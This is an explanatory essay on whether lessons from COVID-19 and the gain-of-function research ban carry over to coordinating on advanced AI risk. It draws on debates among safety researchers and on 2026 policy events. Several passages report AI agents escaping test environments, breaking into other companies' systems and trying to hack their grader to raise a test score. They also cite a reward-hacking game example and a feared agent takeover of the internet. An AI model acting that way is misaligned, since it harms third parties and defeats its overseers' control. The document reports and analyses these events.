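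The gaps in the last three rows are large. The 2025 order promised a strategy for privately funded research within 180 days. The 2026 policy says only that a working group will explore the matter, and it acknowledges that stopping all such research would need new legislation. A 2025 Senate bill would create a permanent board to review risky research, but it would cover only federal funding. Since the ban is a presidential policy, a later administration could withdraw it. The White House will convene a group to "monitor advancements" in computer design, where AI is likely to matter most.

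Critics also think the ban covers too much. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on this research, cautiously supported the 2025 order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. But he told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the final policy could turn out anywhere between too permissive and too restrictive. In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, says she thinks the policy is meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP News, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the ban would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

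The projects that agencies have already stopped give the critics some support. Agencies stopped 40 in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a Chinese account of the dispute, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause the next pandemic. In late July the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency had issued detailed guidance, due by mid-November, and the new review body existed. The ban's reach will depend on how officials interpret "significant negative societal consequences" and whether agencies interpret it consistently.

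### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of talks. In the committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. It commits its parties to better surveillance and to managing the risk of laboratory accidents, but it does not ban any kind of research. It also states that WHO cannot order a country to lock down or close its borders.

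The agreement's most important part, an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing", is still missing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and drug companies that use them would provide some of the resulting products in return. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers should aim in a pandemic to make 20% of their output of vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, at least half of it free. The exchange would address two failures of the COVID years. A country like South Africa would get something in return for reporting a new variant, and poor countries would not have to wait until rich countries had finished buying.

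Governments cannot sign the WHO Pandemic Agreement until they have adopted its annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect. Governments missed the first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and extended it by a year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the remaining disagreements. The African countries and the European Union have each proposed a network of laboratories and binding contracts, but they disagree about who should hold the samples and data, on what terms others may use them, and when a company starts to owe something in return. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should include complete standard contracts or only minimum terms, leaving WHO to negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

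At a meeting in September 2026, negotiators were still discussing how to use the term "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that positions had moved closer and that several delegations saw no reason to rush given the stakes. But one of the Pandemic Agreement's original architects warned that month against losing momentum, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). In November, governments again promised to finish the agreement's PABS annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

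The United States will probably not join the pandemic agreement. President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order also ended US participation in the negotiations. The withdrawal took effect a year later, and WHO lost its largest funder. The agreement's annex may also have little influence over American vaccine makers, including Pfizer and Moderna.

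Governments did finish one reform, amending the International Health Regulations to add a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". The amendments came into force in September 2025, though the United States rejected these too. Declaring a pandemic emergency still does not force anyone to act, and most governments waited after hearing the existing alarm in early 2020.

### How Soares's argument has aged

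The American government, which funds more medical research than any other, has now banned funding for the kind of work that Soares wanted to stop. "Approximately nothing" was a fair description in 2022, but it is out of date, and gain-of-function research is not proof that governments never react to a warning shot.

But Soares was asking for global coordination, and a national funding ban falls well short of that. A virus that escapes in one country can reach all the others. Suppose ten laboratories around the world each have a 1% chance a year of starting a pandemic. The chance that at least one does is 9.6% a year. If one government closes four of them, the chance falls to 5.9%, but people in that country are still exposed to the other six and to any new laboratory that takes over the work abroad.

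The American health department has invited other countries to join the ban. But the American government has left the organisation where countries would most naturally negotiate a shared ban, and has barred its scientists from using federal money for research with China, the country whose agreement would matter most.

His complaint about useful spending has proved more accurate. Governments still spend far less on preparation than their own experts recommended, and the United States has cut back on vaccine technology that worked.

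Neither side expected the ban to come about as it did. It came from a president who blamed a Chinese laboratory for the pandemic and an NIH director best known for opposing lockdowns, whereas Soares's critics had hoped that sensible advisers would gain influence as they became more senior. Roko came closest by predicting that proof of a leak would bring action, but the people in power acted on their belief that a leak had happened, without proof.

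This weakens Soares's claim that a warning shot won't change policy, but it supports his doubt that the policy will be good. After an AI disaster, the public might settle on blaming a foreign rival or a hated company, and lawmakers would then write a law aimed at them. Such a law might still reduce the danger, as the research ban may, but safety advocates could not count on writing it.

The ban also took six and a half years from the start of the pandemic, even though hardly anyone was making money from the research. Campaigners may regard that as a normal pace for a major reform. If the shorter forecasts for AI are right, a response at that pace would help only if a warning shot came very soon.

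## How does the problem posed by advanced AI differ from a pandemic?

A reform that takes six years is too slow to help against a virus that doubles every three days, but it might come soon enough for AI if takeoff is slow. AI researchers began debating such differences in June 2020, in the comments on *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. Rohin Shah gave three reasons there to expect AI to go better than the pandemic: people would have longer to decide, they would meet the same problems first in weaker systems, and they could prevent the harm instead of limiting it.

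### More time to decide

Shah estimated that most institutions took about two months to act on COVID, from mid-January to mid-March. If cases double every three days, two months of unchecked growth means 20 doublings, or about a millionfold increase. In a slow takeoff that doubles world output in four years, the economy grows by about 3% in two months (2^(1/24) ≈ 1.03). AI would improve faster than the economy, but even an ability that triples every year grows by only about 20% in that time. A two-month delay would therefore do much less damage in a slow takeoff than it did in 2020, which makes AI the easier problem in this respect.

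COVID pushed governments into a crisis mode in which they made decisions quickly. Shah doubted that a slow AI takeoff would do the same, which he saw as a drawback. He also thought warning signs might lead to action that did nothing about the risk of extinction.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett questioned the comparison because he thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. The virus was irrelevant until early 2020 and then suddenly mattered everywhere, whereas in a slow takeoff AI systems gradually improve all over the world. If he is right, the failures of 2020 are poor evidence about a slow takeoff. Another commenter replied that there had been warnings before the pandemic. Swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had caused alarm in the previous two decades, and Bill Gates had warned of worse, yet most Western countries had not taken basic precautions.

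Krakovna accepted part of Barnett's point. She had first planned to compare COVID with an AI takeoff lasting months. She suggested that how governments reacted during 2020 is most relevant to a takeoff of that length, and how ready they were before 2020 to a slow one. She also agreed that AI will probably improve more steadily than epidemics get worse, which is a reason for optimism.

Her distinction between the two periods is useful because governments did badly in different ways in each. They left most expert recommendations undone in the decade before COVID, despite having plenty of time, and then reacted late but forcefully in 2020. People who expect a slow takeoff therefore have to rely on the kind of preparation that governments neglected before the pandemic. If Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is about right, the 2020 reaction may be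 the better guide to how governments would respond.

### Meeting the same problems early

Shah's second argument was that COVID created problems nobody had recent experience of. In an earlier epidemic, a country short of masks could buy them from countries without the disease, but in 2020 every country ran short at once. He expected fewer surprises from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers want. He thought its effects would get much worse as systems became more powerful, but its causes would stay much the same, so developers could study them in weaker systems.

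Another participant found it very surprising that an unprecedented technology would bring fewer new problems than a pandemic. Shah explained that he was counting new problems from about two years before the point of no return, when developers would already have seen most of their causes. Krakovna objected that anyone could have predicted the mask shortage. Shah conceded that governments had also failed at familiar problems, so novelty did not explain their failure.

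One commenter described a problem that might not show up early. An AI that has learned to value humans might discover that humans are made of atoms, which would make it unclear what its old goal referred to. Shah replied that people have made the same discovery about themselves. He expected the problem either to cause no trouble or to appear in AI systems less general than humans.

How much people can learn from early AI failures depends on what counts as having already encountered a problem, and this is unclear. In one well-known case, an AI playing a boat-racing game went in circles collecting turbo boosts and never finished the race. Described narrowly, this is a fault in one level of one game, and fixing it helps with nothing else. Described very broadly, it is an AI system failing to do what people want, and solving that would solve the whole problem.

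Events since then support Shah's view of the causes. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they did this to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Like the boat, the agents pursued the score instead of what it was supposed to measure. But developers had known about this kind of failure for years without eliminating it. Early examples make AI easier to study than an unknown virus, but the problems they reveal may still be hard to fix.

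### Preventing the harm altogether

Unlike a new virus, which arises whether or not anyone wants it, a dangerous AI system exists only if somebody builds it. Shah thought this was an important advantage. He would have been pessimistic about any plan to wait for a powerful AI to fail and then mobilise governments against it.

Krakovna pointed out that people can prevent pandemics too, for example by reducing contact with wild animals and making laboratories safer. Shah agreed that this would make pandemics rarer but said societies could not eliminate them with current technology. He also thought the fairest comparison would be with societies' efforts to prevent pandemics, and he wasn't sure they had done badly at that, given what they knew before COVID.

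Prevention is therefore more achievable in principle for AI than for a pandemic. But it has to happen before anyone has been hurt, when governments find it hardest to justify the expense. Its chance of success depends on how many people have to take part.

### Total effort, best shot and weakest link

Economists classify problems like these by whose effort decides the result. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer compared ordinary public goods, where everyone's contributions add up, with two other types. In the first, the weakest effort decides the result. He imagined a round island where each owner builds a sea wall along one stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the others gain nothing by building theirs higher. In the second, the best effort decides the result. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit saves everyone. Scott Barrett later used similar types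 to explain why countries cooperate on some problems and not on others.

| Type | What decides the outcome | Pandemic example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | All contributions added together | Cutting contacts within a country | Repairing software flaws that AI could exploit |
| Best shot | The most successful contribution | Inventing a vaccine | Finding a reliable way to make AI safe |
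| Weakest link | The least successful contribution | Making sure no laboratory lets a virus escape | Making sure nobody builds an uncontrollable system |

A lockdown can work even if many people ignore it. Suppose R is 3, and 80% of people cut their contacts by 85% while the other 20% change nothing. Average contacts fall to 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.32 of normal. If R falls in proportion, it drops to 3 × 0.32 = 0.96, and the epidemic slowly shrinks.

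This simple model spreads everyone's remaining contacts evenly over the population. R is about 2.0 if people who ignore the rules replace their lost contacts by seeing more of one another, and about 0.65 if they meet fewer people instead. Partial compliance may therefore not be enough to end an epidemic, but even with R at 2.0 the epidemic spreads much more slowly than before, so each household that complies does some good.

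If one uncontrollable system is enough to cause a catastrophe, holding back AI leaves much less room for failure than controlling a pandemic. Suppose five developers must all hold back, and each does so with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With twenty developers, it is 12%.

| Chance that each developer holds back | All of five hold back | All of twenty hold back |
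|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

AI developers also have to keep to an agreement for much longer than a lockdown lasts. If each of five developers has a 98% chance of keeping to it in any given year, the chance that all five do so for ten years is 36%.

AI is not a weakest-link problem in every scenario. Many safety researchers have hoped that the first team to build a safe superintelligence could use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. Success would then depend on one team getting there first. One commenter on Krakovna's essay argued that this is less likely to work in a slow takeoff, because the leading team would have a smaller head start and its safety precautions would slow it down. Governments would have to hold back unsafe systems until the safe ones had enough of an advantage, so a slow takeoff gives people more time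 but requires more of them to cooperate.

Developers could also make their decisions less independent. *Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, has developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the related work, and the others pause theirs as soon as they hear. They resume after studying the danger and putting precautions in place. If everyone reliably followed this scheme, the outcome would depend on one joint decision. A 90% chance of making that decision would mean a 90% chance of success, whether there were five developers or twenty. But this dependence may also lead companies to resume when one rival does.

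### Would five people find it easy?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of coordinating a pause in AI development. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) names four people who have said that AI is very dangerous while building it: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind. She asks whether a pause would fail to happen if all four wanted one. They would also need the leader of China to agree, but she thinks he can probably be reasoned with and that they probably have something he wants. She describes the four as rich, powerful and clever, and notes that one has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. But she writes that she doesn't "feel like they are bringing their A game to this."

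The 59% figure is based on five people deciding independently, but they can telephone one another, so it does not refute her. Lockdowns needed millions of households to cooperate, so judging only by the number of people involved, AI should be the easier problem.

Readers who discussed *An easy coordination problem* gave several reasons why coordination might not be easy. One argued that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have "borrowed" power, which investors or owners may withdraw if progress stops. Musk depends less on others in the short run, but he also needs capital. The same reader noted that Musk had made a deal with Altman before, when they founded OpenAI, and had come to regret it. Another commented that chief executives control their companies less than they like people to think.

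A leader might also prefer to race. One reader imagined two companies that could either split the world's resources equally or compete, with a 49% chance each of taking everything and a 2% chance of destroying the world. If a leader values everything exactly twice as much as half, competing is worth 0.49 × 2 = 0.98 times as much as sharing, so sharing is slightly better. If the leader values everything 2.1 times as much as half, competing is worth 1.03 times as much as sharing and looks better. A slightly stronger preference for taking everything is therefore enough to make a race attractive, although this calculation treats the end of the world as no worse than getting nothing, which few leaders would admit to believing.

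Part of Grace's prediction came true five months after her post. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). They had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. Amodei also wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them.

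Amodei's limit is a problem for Grace's argument because the number of people who must agree may grow. Other developers catch up during a pause, so an agreement among five might have to expand to include twenty. Powerful models whose weights anyone can download make this worse, because nobody can then say exactly who the participants are.

To avoid an all-or-nothing agreement, Amodei proposes steps of varying difficulty. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks the easiest would be a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Having rival countries test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles but left each side enough to deter the other.

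A limit on the speed of AI development works well if each developer that slows down gives everyone more time, because partial compliance then does some good, as it does in a lockdown. It helps much less if the timing of the danger depends only on the fastest developer.

Another of Grace's readers thought leaders would stop only when they were personally afraid of what they were building. Some evidence supports this. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies, Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios. By late November, Anthropic had postponed training its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). So companies can hold back on their own for a while, which is more than the pessimists expected,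 but a slow takeoff might require much longer than a few months.

### Who profits from the danger?

AI companies earn more as their systems become more capable, whereas almost nobody makes money by spreading a virus. Lockdowns hurt many businesses, but the companies that earned the most from COVID sold vaccines, tests and masks, which helped fight the disease. AI companies may keep earning more from more capable systems until one becomes uncontrollable.

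Self-interest also worked differently in 2020, since staying at home protected the person who did it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world does not yet have the tools to slow everyone down together. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market depends on the AI boom, so millions of people with savings in shares would also lose money if AI development slowed.

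Incentives make it harder to coordinate against the risks of advanced AI than against a pandemic, and uncertainty about where the danger begins makes those incentives worse. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, cites experiments in which players share the cost of avoiding a climate catastrophe. Cooperation collapses when players are uncertain about the threshold for disaster, even if they want to cooperate and understand what is at stake.

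Suppose ten players can pay into a fund, and each loses £50 unless the fund reaches £150. If nine have paid £15 each, the tenth clearly gains by paying £15 to avoid losing £50. Now suppose the players know only that the threshold is somewhere between £100 and £200. Once the fund has reached £100, each extra pound reduces the chance of the loss by one percentage point. This is worth £5 to the group but only 50p to the player who pays it. Selfish players therefore stop paying, and the group loses £500 that it could certainly have saved by paying £200.

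An epidemic has a known threshold. It grows when R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1, and officials can estimate R. If R is only slightly above 1, the epidemic grows slowly and the country has time to bring it back down. By contrast, nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before its developers lose control of it, so each company can tell itself that one more model is safe.

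Mengesha thinks doubt about what others will do is part of the problem, and proposes a public register of plans. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. They might also put up money that they would lose if they failed to act. The register would not show anyone where the threshold was, but it could make each of them more confident that others would stop too.

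### Seeing the danger and recognising it

Barnett expected people to notice AI more easily than COVID. It took months of careful analysis to establish that the virus was worse than seasonal flu, and most people could not see its effects around them the way they see the effects of cars. The disease also seemed natural and mainly killed old people, whom he thought society worries about less. In a slow takeoff, by contrast, AI would be doing a large part of the world's work before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

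Krakovna replied that people might notice AI's economic effects without realising that far more powerful systems were coming. She thought that if every home had a general-purpose robot, some owners would take the danger more seriously, while others would say that their own robot had never tried to take over the world. She expected concern to grow steadily but did not expect wide agreement until late. She also thought it had been clear from the start that COVID was much more contagious than flu.

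AI is easier to see than a virus, but its danger is harder to detect. A laboratory can test whether a patient has COVID, and the cases can then be counted. International health rules can set deadlines for reporting an outbreak because governments broadly agree on what an outbreak is. Mengesha points out that harm from AI often has no such clear boundaries. If a model copied itself out of a company's computers but couldn't improve itself, officials would have to decide whether that was an emergency.

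The public is also more familiar with pandemics, which helps the response, since everyone has been ill and has heard of plagues. But one participant in the 2020 debate expected many of the important decisions about AI to be made by technology companies full of specialists who understand the problem. That would be an advantage over 2020, when ministers had to learn about exponential growth in a hurry. The same participant warned that internal politics would cause these companies to fail in their own way, and that some would be as cautious as New Zealand while others would be unable to slow down.

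### Allies for the danger

Wei Dai thought COVID had shown how politics would interfere with the response to AI. He predicted that AI risk would become a partisan issue, and that a dangerous AI system would easily find human "allies" who would help prevent an effective response. He thought making institutions more competent would therefore require large reforms to democratic politics. He was pessimistic about such reforms because many people already want them, and any easy ones would have happened by now.

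COVID became partisan in the United States even though the virus could not argue or lobby for itself. AI already has investors, customers and governments that want it to continue, and a sufficiently capable system might also help persuade people to let it. This makes coordination on AI politically harder than coordination on a pandemic. In September 2026 David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls for restraint were an attempt to get rules that favoured them, or "an election-season psyop".

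Krakovna suggested that in a slow takeoff, people could use powerful but still limited AI systems to improve their institutions before more dangerous systems arrived. She said it was unclear how well this would work.

### Learning from mistakes

Societies could recover from acting late in 2020 because they had repeated chances to respond. Whenever people relaxed their precautions too much, nearly everyone survived and could resume them.

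Small AI accidents could also make people more careful, and some would be easier to correct than an outbreak. A company can switch off a faulty model that runs on its own computers, which nobody could do with the virus. But a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and nobody could regain control of a system powerful enough to resist. AI failures are therefore easier to correct at first and much harder later, which is dangerous if people conclude from the early accidents that they can always fix things afterwards.

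Mengesha makes a related argument about institutions. Health and nuclear authorities built up their systems over decades, often in response to disasters. AI could do more harm and leave less time to respond, so its regulators may have to learn to work together before a disaster happens.

### Was COVID the easy version?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern described the pandemic as existential risk "on easy mode". Respected people had given detailed warnings of a pandemic for decades. There were famous precedents, preparation was cheap, and the virus spread slowly enough for people to watch it coming for months. Simple measures such as travel bans and contact tracing could stop it, and did in some places, but most of the world still failed. Gwern expected AI to be hard because it would have none of these advantages. He thought nobody should count on institutions to cope with an AI takeoff faster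 than several decades.

Failing at an easier problem predicts failing at a harder one only if the easier problem was easier in the respects that caused the failure. A runner who drops out of a five-kilometre race from exhaustion will not finish a marathon, but one who missed the race because of work might well finish a marathon held on a day off.

Gwern's argument is strongest for the years before 2020, when governments neglected cheap preparation because its benefits were distant. The benefits of preparing for AI are at least as distant and harder to picture, so we should expect the same neglect. Soares reasons similarly about gain-of-function research. The fear of looking foolish by acting early also applies to AI, because there is no daily death count to justify an unpopular decision.

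The argument is weaker for February and March 2020. Waiting did so much harm then because the virus multiplied within days, which made COVID harder in this respect than a slow AI takeoff. British advisers also doubted that millions of people would stay at home, but that doubt hardly matters if the main task is to restrain a few companies.

Gwern also blamed American health agencies for obstructing the response to protect their own position. A participant in the 2020 debate expected any AI regulator to behave similarly, using the one tool it knew in order to justify its existence. Shah thought this was probably unfair even to the FDA. He was reluctant to believe that small groups working full time on something are so irrational about their own goals. If he is right, the agencies' mistakes in 2020 had other causes, and it is unclear whether those would affect AI.

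Profit and rivalry are perhaps the greatest obstacles to restraining AI, but they had little to do with the failure to prepare for COVID. They make AI a harder problem than a pandemic, but the evidence for this comes from the AI industry, and the COVID-19 response adds little to it.

One commenter argued that COVID and climate change were both easy problems, and that humanity made them at least 10 to 100 times more damaging than necessary. By the same ratio, the commenter wrote, if a perfect response to AI would still lose 1% of the future's value through bad luck, the real response might lose 10% to 100%. A critic replied that nobody can measure what a perfect response to COVID would have achieved. The estimate does depend heavily on the standard chosen, since the American death toll looks far worse next to New Zealand's than next to Sweden's.

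## Has the response to AI so far followed the pandemic's course?

The comparison between AI and COVID reached a mass audience in February 2026 through *Something big is happening in AI*, an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up. Shumer (2026) asks readers to remember February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper seemed strange, and how completely life changed over the next three weeks. He thought AI was in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID. The essay had 75 million views on X when the journalist Max Read discussed it in *A.I.'s pandemic moment*.

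If the response to AI follows the pandemic's course, people and governments will dismiss early warnings as exaggerated, then switch abruptly to alarm. The danger will become a partisan issue, countries will respond separately, and governments will act only after visible harm. Events in 2026 allow a preliminary check of each prediction.

### A forecast about jobs

Shumer argued from his own work, in which he would describe an app he wanted, leave his computer for four hours and come back to a finished product that needed no corrections. He expected lawyers, accountants and writers to have the same experience soon, and said the people building AI expected this in one to five years. He advised paying $20 a month for the best models, practising for an hour a day and building up some savings.

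Shumer forecasts economic disruption, whereas Krakovna and the others who drew lessons from COVID in 2020 were worried about catastrophe. Their concern was with systems that escape control or that people use to kill on a large scale, while an AI that takes over a lawyer's work may do exactly what its owner wants. Each reader can follow Shumer's advice alone, as each shopper could buy toilet paper in 2020. A government can also still help people after they have lost their jobs. Mass unemployment among lawyers would prove Shumer right, but neither that nor full employment would show whether AI could end humanity. He gave a range of one to five years, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

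Shumer's critics mostly argued about the same pandemic comparison. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply also titled *Something big is happening in AI*, called his essay irresponsible. They thought that opening with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people, and that frightened voters were already pushing legislators to clamp down on AI. They also thought the panicked behaviour of 2020 was misguided even as a response to a pandemic, and Lind made a similar argument about overreaction in September. Chilson and Frazier see AI as a tool that anyone can direct, and they describe a father who used it to research his son's illness and find the right experts. That is a fair answer to Shumer's suggestion that a few hundred researchers are deciding everyone's future, but it does not address AI systems that do things nobody told them to do, which had become the main worry by the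 summer.

John Coogan, who hosts a technology show, objected to the mathematics in *AI Is Not Covid*. Infections follow a logistic curve, which starts out like an exponential one and flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect:

growth rate = initial growth rate × (1 − share of people already infected)

A virus spreads more slowly as more people catch it. When 1% of people have caught it, it still spreads at 99% of its initial rate, but by the time half have, the rate has halved. Coogan thinks AI has far more room to grow, since it uses less than 1% of the world's energy. But he expects its effects on ordinary life to come as a series of growth curves that each level off, with bottlenecks and time to adjust.

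The objection does little to weaken a comparison with February 2020, because the two curves look almost the same at the start. (Real infections also came in waves, partly because people reacted to them.) Coogan's better point is that anyone could catch the virus, while in early 2026 AI agents mostly affected people who worked with software and not, for example, surgeons, whose patients still wanted a human to operate.

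Read preferred deindustrialisation or the internet as a parallel for AI. Both took decades, and their most striking effects were social and political, so anyone who watched only the economic statistics might have missed them. Neither had a single moment that proved one side of the argument wrong. Read thought the pandemic comparison was popular because the range of credible futures was narrowing. People talked less about an existential singularity, and fewer dismissed AI as a scam. He expected the excitement to die down in late 2026 or early 2027.

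Read may well be right about jobs. But deindustrialisation is a poor parallel for an AI accident, because factories close over years and an AI system can break into a company in an afternoon. By September, television news was interviewing a researcher about human extinction, so the public debate had not narrowed in the way he described.

### Were the warnings dismissed?

The response to AI has mostly followed the pandemic's course so far. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he and others expected AI to reshape every area of policy within a few years. But policymakers judged it by what it could do at the time, saw something like a new consumer app or cryptocurrency, and left it alone. Safety advocates settled for modest requests, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, because nothing more seemed possible. Amodei runs one of the companies that governments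 left alone and may be too kind to his own side, but governments made a similar mistake in January 2020, when they judged COVID by its small case counts.

The warnings about AI were public. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) lists researchers who resigned over safety, including Geoffrey Hinton (Google, 2023), Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI, 2024), and Mrinank Sharma (Anthropic, early 2026). It also cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% to 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

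Some of the dismissal of AI risk happened inside AI companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. These executives had less excuse than most governments did in February 2020, because their own staff had warned them about the company's product.

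California and the European Union had passed AI laws before the incidents of 2026, so not every government ignored the warnings. And ignoring a warning is a mistake only if the warning is right, as the pandemic warnings were. Events have confirmed the narrower warning about AI, that systems would break rules to achieve a goal, but the warning about extinction remains a forecast.

### The alarm of September

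Between July and September, three companies disclosed that their models had reached outside their test environments. OpenAI's case was the most serious. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta reported one (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the fullest argument that these incidents mattered. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

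The public took little notice of the risks of AI until 9 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His post had 170 million views within a week. Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what researchers believed, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

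Smith says he does not know why this resignation spread when the earlier ones had not. He suggests it may have been because AI had just solved one of the most important open problems in mathematics, because the OpenAI incident had unsettled people, or because the models had become much more capable. In 2020, *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* described a scenario with a similarly unexplained change of attitude. This sudden shift is the prediction that has most clearly come true.

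It is much less certain that the alarm will last. People's caution about COVID faded when deaths fell, and a few months without an AI incident might calm the public too, even if the systems were becoming more dangerous. One early sign is a poll for the newsletter Transformer, published in December, which found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). But answering a poll requires none of the sacrifice that staying at home for two months did in 2020.

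### Has AI become a party issue?

The alarm at first brought Republicans and Democrats together, although Wei Dai had predicted in 2020 that AI risk would become partisan. A day after Coxon's post, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. By 15 September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Another Republican, John Kennedy, was about to introduce an AI "kill switch" bill. Bernie Sanders, on the left, wanted to ban superintelligence and imprison people who worked on it for 20 years. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that none of these bills had a date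 for a vote.

As the election approached, Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and David Sacks, an ally of President Trump, suggested that the companies' calls for restraint might be an election trick. By 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

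This split is milder than the one over COVID, which was visible within weeks in how far apart people kept. Politicians in both parties seem to think voters want protection. Writing for Transformer, Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran advises his party to offer safeguards that still let America move fast, while Democrat Lori Trahan tells hers not to wait until 2028 to provide them. Dai's prediction has started to come true in Washington, but it is too early to say whether ordinary voters will divide the same way.

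### Different countries, different rules

National policies on AI differ. The EU and China each have their own rules for reporting incidents. The White House has proposed a framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy.

These differences are weak evidence about how countries respond to alarm, because they all existed before September. In March 2020 most rich countries adopted the same restrictions within two weeks. There is little sign so far that governments are copying one another like this on AI. A few days after Coxon resigned, White described policymakers around the world as stuck on how to balance safety and innovation (*AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*).

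The United States and China made some progress together. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomes in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A hotline might prevent delays like the one Thai scientists faced in January 2020, but it would not commit either country to slowing AI development.

### Acting only after harm

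The American government acted after incidents, but before any had done serious damage. On 29 September, 20 days after Coxon's post, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI. The six companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of the board in charge of the whole system.

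The accord's speed compares well with the 53 days between the WHO's emergency declaration and the British lockdown. But it is much weaker than a lockdown, which was law. The accord creates no new legal duties, though it mentions possible future laws. Trump, who had resisted calls for a slowdown and for new safety rules, called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

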